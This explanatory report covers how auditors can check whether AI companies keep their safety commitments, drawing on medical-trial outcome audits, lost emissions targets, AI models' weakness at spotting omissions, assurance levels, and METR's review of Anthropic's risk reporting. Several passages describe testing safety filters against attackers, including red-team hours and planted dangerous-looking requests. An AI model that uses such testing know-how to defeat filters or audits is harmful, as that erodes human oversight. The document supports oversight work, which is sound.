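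Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments gives a rough measure of coder agreement in audits of AI companies. Its two coders agreed on 75.6% of their judgements before the team settled their disagreements, and companies ended up with about 53% of the points. If both coders awarded points at that rate, they would agree about half the time by chance. Their kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, would then be only about 0.51.

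Clear written instructions can help graders agree. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, asked pairs of AI models to grade how much particular details of a medical consultation mattered. Agreement between the models (kappa) was 0.18 without a written standard and 0.66 with one. The two tests used different pairs of models and different details, so the standard may not explain the whole increase. But auditors who weight commitments by importance face the same problem, so they should write down what makes a commitment essential before anyone starts grading.

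### What a second coder adds

If Larkfield's auditor adds a second coder who is just as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, the number of losses they find depends on how they combine their flags.

| Rule | Losses found, out of 20 | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coder | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Flag a line if either coder flags it | 19.8 | 15.2 | 57% |
| Flag a line only if both coders flag it | 16.2 | 0.8 | 95% |

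Rereading the lines the coders disagree about is better than following either rule mechanically. On average, the coders agree in flagging 17 lines and disagree about 18. If they settle those 18 correctly, they will find almost every loss with about one false flag.

Screening studies for medical reviews comes close to this ideal. Researchers who review the evidence on a treatment first screen hundreds or thousands of abstracts for relevant studies. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues in which single reviewers missed 13% of the relevant studies and pairs missed 3%. If the two reviewers' mistakes had been independent, pairs would have missed about 2%. However, screeners look for something that is on the page, and people may be worse at noticing that something has been removed.

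A second coder helps less if both coders overlook the same things. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard through a footnote about which employees the standard covered. Any number of coders who skip footnotes would miss that change. If one of Larkfield's 20 losses is hidden this way, a second coder who skips footnotes raises recall to about 95% instead of 99%, and more such coders can't raise it much further.

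Two coders who make identical mistakes have a kappa of 1, even if they miss many omissions. Two coders with independent mistakes and 90% accuracy agree on 82% of Larkfield's lines, which gives a kappa of only 0.53, yet together they can find nearly everything. An audit team therefore needs people who read differently, such as a lawyer who checks the definitions and an engineer who knows what a test can measure.

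### Outcomes that disappear from clinical trials

Medical researchers are supposed to state before a trial which outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. If they could later drop disappointing outcomes and add flattering ones, a useless drug might appear to work. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked for such changes in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They compared each article with the trial's original protocol, or with its entry in a public registry if they could not find a protocol from before the trial began. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article disclosed the change.

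The articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes, which are the main results a trial is designed to test, and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the authors had not declared as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 had a discrepancy. The team sent the journals a letter about each of these trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

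| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published | How the journal responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | Argued that the discrepancies did not affect how readers should interpret the trials |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 | Published the letters online and formally corrected one trial |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 | Cited lack of space and said that errors in registries were mainly a matter for the people who run them |
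| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 | Took 150 days on average and left the trials' authors to reply |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 | Said that any interested reader could compare the documents |

The argument about space is weak, because the articles had room for hundreds of unplanned outcomes. The *New England Journal of Medicine* was right that readers could compare the documents, at least where a protocol was public, but each comparison took trained researchers one to seven hours. *Annals* editors also objected that researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome. Goldacre and colleagues agreed, and asked only that researchers disclose the change.

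COMPare is the best evidence that a careful text audit can be precise. One researcher coded each trial, a second checked the coding, and a senior academic repeated it in full. The team identified 756 discrepancies and later learned of two errors, both in which it had recorded an outcome as missing when the article reported it in very different words. The published counts imply 386 flags for missing outcomes, so the known error rate for those flags was about 0.5%. Other errors may have gone unnoticed, but the team published every coding sheet, and the journals and authors had good reason to look for mistakes.

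The share of omissions that a line-by-line audit finds is unknown. The team found further misreporting in one trial after the deadline for letters had passed, so its first reading had missed some.

One dispute shows why an auditor needs to record the date and condition of each promise. Researchers running a hepatitis C trial had promised to report how many patients had no detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended. An editor at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that the article already gave this result, but pointed to a figure for week four of treatment. The wording was almost the same, but a patient whose virus is undetectable while taking a drug may relapse after stopping it.

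An audit of an AI plan probably couldn't be much more precise than COMPare. Trial registries have a separate field for each outcome and keep dated versions, whereas a safety strategy may split one promise across its main text, a definition and a footnote. Even in medicine, only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol that predated the trial, and one trial had three different lists of outcomes from the same period.

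### Climate targets that nobody reported missing

Companies' emissions targets show what an audit can miss if it relies on organisations to report their own failures. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracks 1,041 firms that had set targets for 2020, using records from CDP, which collects companies' climate disclosures.

By 2021, 633 firms (61%) had met their targets and 88 (8.5%) had missed them. The other 320 (31%) had stopped mentioning their targets without ever disclosing the result, so Jiang and colleagues described them as having "disappeared". Only 15% of these disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain most of them.

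Some of the 320 firms had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one for a later year. But among those whose target was a fixed cut in total emissions, 63% would have missed it, judging by their disclosed emissions. If that share applied to all 320, about 200 more firms would have failed, and the true failure rate would be about 28% instead of 8.5%. An auditor who counted only the reported failures would then have found fewer than a third of all failures.

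The media reported only three of the 88 known failures, all at firms that had admitted them in their own reports, and none of the disappearances. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction from investors, the media or rating agencies when firms missed their targets. Firms had received better media coverage and environmental ratings when they announced those targets.

Targets disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon, possibly because firms there have more to lose by admitting failure. If so, stronger rules could lead some organisations to hide lost goals instead of keeping them. An auditor can guard against this by starting from an old, independently stored list of promises, as Jiang and colleagues did, because the current plan will include only the promises that the organisation still wants to discuss.

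### Why AI models overlook missing text

In 2025, AI models were surprisingly poor at noticing what a text had left out. This matters because auditors will want to use models, which can read a 50-page policy in seconds. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, then asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed software changes.

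The test used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. Larkfield's single auditor would score 78%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, and no model scored above 40% on the software changes. When Fu and colleagues instead added lines that did not belong, three of the models scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on software.

The difference probably comes from attention, the mechanism these models use to relate each piece of text to relevant pieces elsewhere. An added line gives the model text to relate to the rest, but a deleted line leaves none. Fu and colleagues tested this explanation by inserting the words "missing line" at each deletion, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on software changes rose from 36% to 65%. The marker also told the model where to look, so the result supports the explanation without proving it.

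These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from early 2025, and Fu and colleagues pointed out that a simple program could solve the whole test by comparing the two files. A current model that can run code can do the same. But a company usually writes its plan as a new document in new words, rather than by deleting lines from a copy of its strategy. Comparing those files wouldn't show whether "appropriate governance function" means the same as three named councils.

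### Omissions in rewritten text

Fox and colleagues tested this harder problem in 2026 with notes of medical consultations. They corrected each note against a transcript of the consultation, then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. They asked AI judges to score each note against the transcript and checked whether each flawed copy scored lower than its accurate original, which would happen half the time by chance.

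Across eight versions of the judge, the success rate was 79–94% when a fact had been added or altered but only 50–63% when one was missing. Asking the best version eight times and combining the answers raised its rate from 59% to 63%. Repeated answers from one model tend to miss the same things, and combining them doesn't correct the errors they share.

The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript, such as a penicillin allergy, and then checked whether the note recorded each one. One version of this procedure found 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3% of the accurate ones. A cheaper version, which used a single prompt and gave the model more time to reason, found 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. If 20 out of 100 notes had an omission, the cheaper version would flag about 12 notes, about seven of them correctly, and miss the other 13 or so that had omissions.

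This is evidence for auditing line by line. Splitting a strategy into single commitments before looking at the plan gives an auditor, human or machine, something definite to search for. Fox and colleagues also found that averaging the results hid most of the omissions, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact found 2.7 times as many omissions as averaging did, for the same number of false alarms. This supports listing missing essential commitments next to the coverage figure.

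When the note still mentioned the missing fact somewhere else, the first method caught none of the omissions and the second caught four of 57. Safety documents have the same problem. A model searching Anthropic's roadmap could easily take the leftover mention of "systematic alignment audits" as proof that the roadmap still includes the retired alignment goal.

People may not share the models' weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did about as well on omissions as on other mistakes. The task was different, so the figures can't be compared directly with the models' results, but they suggest that adding a person to a team of AI coders could help more than adding another copy of the same model.

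### Where automated checks already work

Models do much better when both documents are lists. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* describes a system that compares the outcomes researchers registered on ClinicalTrials.gov with the results they later posted there. The system found 96% of missing outcomes and 98% of added ones. For outcome changes of any kind, its recall was 97% and its precision 95%. It cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model.

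The website stores each outcome as a separate entry, which probably explains much of the gap between this result and the one for medical notes. A company could make audits easier by numbering the commitments in its strategy and using the same numbers in its plan.

Even a line-by-line audit can miss a goal that has been narrowed. In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) asked small, freely available models whether a planned outcome matched a reported one. One model repeatedly accepted partial matches. If researchers plan to measure pain and knee movement but report only pain, they have left out half of what they planned, even though the wording that remains matches exactly.

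The researchers then told the models to require every part of the planned outcome. This helped two of the four, but Llama 3 became so strict that it recognised only 33% of the true matches. A vote among three different models did better than any one of them. The published scores imply that the vote wrongly accepted about 7% of the pairs that did not match and rejected 21% of those that did. An auditor would overlook a loss when a pair was wrongly accepted and raise a false alarm when one was wrongly rejected.

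Requirements tracing is harder to automate. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) tested eight models from 2024 on four sets of engineering documents and found that the results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. The paper suggests having models propose links and people review them. It also cites a small preliminary study in which a model found 85% of the true links, but only 38% of the links it proposed were right. In an audit, each missed link makes a kept commitment look lost. If each of Larkfield's 80 surviving commitments had one link and the model missed 15% of them, it would wrongly flag 12 commitments as lost. An invented link does more harm because it hides a real loss.

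A model may also make mistakes when listing the strategy's commitments, before it compares them with the plan. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models are much better at judging whether an item belongs on a list than at writing the full list. When the models reviewed a finished list, they caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. If a model leaves a commitment off its list, nobody will check whether the plan includes it.

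More time to reason nearly solved this problem for two advanced models when a clear rule defined the list, such as all the words with a double letter. It helped less when the models had to write software tests from a description, and GPT-5.1 did not improve. Finding the commitments in a safety strategy is probably closer to the second task, because no simple rule separates a commitment from a hope. A person should therefore check the list of commitments against the strategy before the model starts tracing them.

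### Testing the auditor

*Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) evaluates models that link a software project's goals to online discussions about them. It reports how many of the top five suggested links were correct, but not what share of all the true links the models found, because nobody had a complete list. Auditors of AI plans can likewise check whether the omissions they flag are real, but can't count how many they missed.

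Planting losses, as Fox and colleagues did, gives an estimate of how reliably an audit finds them. Before the audit, a colleague of the auditor could make 20 changes to a copy of Larkfield's plan by deleting four commitments, narrowing four, replacing four with easier tasks, adding conditions to four and postponing four. If the auditor finds all four deletions but only one of the narrowed commitments, readers should doubt a report of "no narrowing". The estimate would be rough, because there are only four examples of each kind, and probably optimistic, because invented losses may be easier to spot than real ones.

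The table combines the evidence for each kind of loss. "Data" means a study measured something closely comparable, though all of these studies were in medicine. "Inference" means the rating rests on reasoning from related evidence. The ratings cover only losses that appear in the documents, not those visible only from inside an organisation.

| Kind of loss | How reliably a text audit finds it | Basis | Reason |
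|---|---|---|---|
| Omission, with both documents in list form | High | Data | An automated check found 96% of missing trial outcomes, and COMPare knew of two errors in about 386 flags |
| Omission, with the promise still mentioned elsewhere | Low for AI models | Data | Two methods caught none and 7% of such cases in medical notes |
| Omission, with the promise still mentioned elsewhere | Moderate for people | Inference | Someone who traces each line to a task can see that a passing mention has no task behind it |
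| Narrowing | Moderate | Data on the type of mistake, inference on the rating | One small model repeatedly accepted partial matches, and stricter instructions caused new errors in another |
| Substitution | Moderate if the promise names a specific measure, low otherwise | Inference | The hepatitis C dispute turned on expert knowledge of what the two measurements meant |
| Added condition in the same passage | High | Inference | Models are good at noticing added facts and outcomes, but nobody tested them on conditions |
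| Added condition in a footnote, definition or separate document | Low to moderate | Inference | Coders who read only the main text share the same blind spot |
| Postponement from one stated date to another | High | Inference | The auditor only has to compare two dates |
| Postponement with no new date | Low | Inference | The text looks the same as an omission, and 31% of firms with emissions targets never disclosed the result |

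## What an auditor must see beyond published text

An auditor could find every goal lost between a company's published documents and still miss a safeguard that nobody paid for or that never worked. The evidence of those failures is in budgets, decision records, test results and the confidential versions of documents that companies publish only in part.

### Losses that leave no public trace

Anthropic gives its full Frontier Safety Roadmap to all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but its policy allows it to redact the public version. Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company, redacts four of the 20 goals in its plan. An outside auditor finds 15 of the 16 public goals intact and reports coverage of 94%. Coverage of all 20 goals could be as low as 75%, if Larkfield has dropped all four redacted goals, or as high as 95%, if it has kept them.

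Outsiders rarely see budgets either. Journalists needed anonymous sources to establish that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received close to 20% of the company's computing power. An auditor with the quarterly allocation records could have compared the chips the team received with each interpretation of the promise.

Companies can also grant exceptions without announcing them. At Anthropic, one executive, the responsible scaling officer, decides how to interpret the safety policy. Staff can report suspected breaches, and the board gets quarterly updates on these reports. But Anthropic says only that it "may" tell the public if it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk.

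A badly completed task is even harder to detect, because the company itself may not know about it. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens requests for dangerous material, in this case about chemical and biological weapons. An auditor checking Anthropic's policy line by line during those months would have found the safeguard there and marked it as kept.

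### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that auditors get secure access to confidential information about the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them. That could include a model's internal workings, training processes, allocations of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust.

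| Level | How the auditor works | What the audit could confirm | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular AI system | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
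| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and checks more claims directly | A wider range of the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Investigates possible deception as well as error | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 auditor could attack Larkfield's filter and report that it held, but might never learn that Larkfield had left secure storage out of its plan, because testing the model doesn't show how the company stores the weights. An AAL-2 auditor could ask for records of the $9 million in spending and interview the head of security. If managers had forged the records, the auditor might not notice. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, so a clean result today still depends partly on the company's honesty.

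Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to lapse when the assumptions behind it stop being true. If Larkfield passes an audit in March and changes its model in April, customers shouldn't be able to mistake the March result for a current one.

### Checking the step and checking the result

In a procedural review, an auditor checks whether a company took the step it promised, while in a substantive review the auditor checks whether the step reduced the risk. Larkfield promised that its filter would survive 300 hours of attacks by outside testers. A procedural reviewer would check the testers' timesheets and signed report. A substantive reviewer would also ask whether the testers were skilled enough to break the filter and whether they tried the attacks a real group of attackers would use.

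Anthropic designed its roughly yearly compliance review to be procedural, and in its policy it instructs the reviewer not to focus on "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on schedule and gave the complete text to at least 200 employees. Anthropic could still pass the review if a report reached the wrong conclusion about a model.

The policy has a separate process for reviewing the content of Risk Reports. Outside experts read a version with only legally necessary redactions and have 30 days to comment publicly on its evidence and reasoning. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. But the policy requires this full process only in limited circumstances, which depend partly on whether Anthropic's leaders or the Trust consider the public version significantly redacted.

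METR (2026) reviewed the substance of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of staff who used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. A reviewer who checked only procedure would have had no reason to object, since Anthropic had done the survey and reported the results.

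METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

Testing a safeguard directly has limits too. If Larkfield's filter misses 1% of dangerous requests, a reviewer who tries 100 of them at random has a 37% chance of seeing no failures (0.99^100). With 300 requests, the chance falls to about 5%. A procedural review costs less and gives clearer results, so it makes sense to do one first and reserve direct testing for the safeguards that matter most.

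### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

Even reviewers of the same report can differ in how much they see. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report, so they saw more than the public did, but only what Anthropic had chosen to write down. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

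METR had much better access for the work it published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

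METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, again with substantial uncertainty.

Anthropic uses some models that it never releases, so the internal data changed the results. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points to the value of knowing when each model became available to most employees. With those dates, METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration on one benchmark index from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

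METR also questioned how Anthropic had described AI's acceleration of research in its August Risk Report. Brinsa reports that in the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up research considerably but put the factor at less than two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one private indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

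The public sentence was consistent with 1.97, so an auditor with only the public report could not have called it wrong. But Anthropic left out its doubt, which mattered because the company's policy imposes a set of duties if the rate of progress doubles. A reader of the public report would have thought those duties were further away than Anthropic believed they might be.

METR's access still fell short of what an auditor would need to rule out deception. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews. It did not try the unreleased models, and had not asked to.

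### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated reason was that competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which findings depended on redacted evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz reports that the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop AI from speeding up research much further. METR had found none that would prevent further acceleration, but readers cannot check that finding without the analysis.

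A second opinion would be useful here because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team was not unanimous on the twofold estimate. Another expert with the same data might have reached a different figure, but an expert with only the public report can't properly test METR's estimate.

A committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic to explain the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

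Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a competitor that learned how to speed up its research could worsen the danger METR was investigating. But Anthropic could keep this information from competitors and still share it with some public authorities. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full audit reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. A regulator with secure facilities could then have a second expert check METR's reasoning.

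### Auditors who work for the board

Companies in other industries also employ their own auditors. These internal auditors report to the board, so the managers whose work they check do not control what the board hears. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that internal audit is standard in listed companies and financial firms, and adapts it to AI companies.

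They describe three kinds of audit. A model audit examines what a model can do and how reliable its safeguards are. It gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most and goes out of date fastest. A system audit checks whether security, monitoring and incident response work in practice. A governance audit checks who can approve a release, overrule a warning or stop a project, and its results stay current longest. At Larkfield, a system audit would be the most likely to reveal that nobody had built the secure storage, and a governance audit would be the most likely to reveal who had approved the launch without it.

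How often audits happen also matters. Suppose a fault in Larkfield's filter lasts one month and an auditor tests the filter once a year on a random date. The test has a one in twelve chance of falling within that month. Four evenly spaced tests a year raise the chance to one in three, and continuous monitoring could catch the fault within days.

An internal auditor can see confidential information without it leaving the company, but is still a company employee. Gomez and colleagues therefore favour having a chief audit executive on staff who brings in outside specialists. That would help with expertise and independence, though the public would still learn nothing if the board kept the results to itself.

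In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed that an outside party check whether a company follows its own framework. They described minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of the review, which differ in who does the work, what evidence the reviewer sees and how much the company publishes. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks yet covered companies' compliance with their frameworks.

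### What the law makes companies prove

A major objection to California's SB 53 is that the state cannot systematically verify what companies tell it. A developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit, so the state relies heavily on incident reports, whistleblowers and companies' own statements. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex shows the weakness of this arrangement, since it arose from a safety report in which OpenAI disclosed its reading of the disputed clause. Without that disclosure, outsiders might not have known there was anything to dispute.

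Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company's board or an equivalent body must receive an assessment of whether the company's risk management works. Gomez and colleagues point out that companies can choose internal or external assessors. The AI Act also lets the European Commission request documents and evaluate models itself, so it does not have to depend on either kind of assessor.

In the United States, the White House Accord's signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. The minimum internal standards due on 31 January 2027 could determine whether those auditors check that procedures were followed or that safeguards work. An auditor can confirm that Larkfield met a requirement to "test the filter every quarter" by checking four dates. If the standard instead requires that "skilled outsiders cannot defeat the filter in 300 hours", the auditor has to find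 out what happened in the test.

### Leaks and the auditor's security

Every outsider with access to confidential data gives attackers another target. METR (2026) reported two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

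One way to protect sensitive information is to keep it at the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given METR's staff company equipment and workspace. Brundage and colleagues suggest restricting the most sensitive information to a few auditors who work on site under strict confidentiality agreements. They also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly. Auditors would then need to check the AI system, since it could leave out the fact they were looking for.

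Having auditors work on site reduces the risk of a leak but gives the company more control over them. If Larkfield can cancel an auditor's pass, the auditor may hesitate to ask unwelcome questions. A contract could fix the period of access in advance and require Larkfield to tell its board and a regulator if it ended access early.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out criteria for independence that exclude evaluators who hold Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially. METR's refusal of payment deals with part of the problem, but an auditor can also have non-financial ties to a company.

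In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR was neither independent enough nor large enough to check Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the conflict rules for financial auditors. Gyges also objected that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave METR.

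In its November findings, METR publicly criticised the wording of the August report, which is evidence against the suspicion that it would simply approve Anthropic's work. The objection about authority remains, because METR could not make Anthropic change anything and needed the company's permission to publish confidential evidence.

Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want alternatives to payment by the audited company. For example, all developers could pay into a fund, and a regulator could choose who audits whom. A separate body would accredit auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The United States has had a similar board to oversee the auditors of public companies since the Enron scandal.

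### When the audit becomes a ritual

Better access and independent funding would not prevent box-ticking. The accounting scholar Michael Power described the problem in *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of how auditing spread through British public life. Inspecting the work itself is often difficult, so auditors check the organisation's system for controlling it. Organisations then produce the records that auditors want, and the audit can reassure the public while revealing little about the quality of the work. When something goes wrong, the usual response is more auditing.

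Only the first of the White House Accord's four layers of protection monitors the models themselves. The other three are an internal team, an auditor and a board committee. If they all rely on the first layer's records, one faulty test could go undetected at every layer.

Audits can still be useful if Power is right. METR could question the wording of the August report because it had also read the private version, and a certificate of compliance would not have revealed the difference between the two. Power's argument favours auditors who can choose their own tests over those who only confirm the results of the company's tests. Brundage and colleagues ask for this freedom, and for protection against companies that tailor their systems to the audit.

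At Larkfield, an auditor could slip 50 harmless imitations of dangerous requests into ordinary traffic without telling the filter team when they would arrive. If the filter stopped only 20 of them, the auditor would know that the safeguard did not work, even if the records accurately showed that it had run every day as promised.
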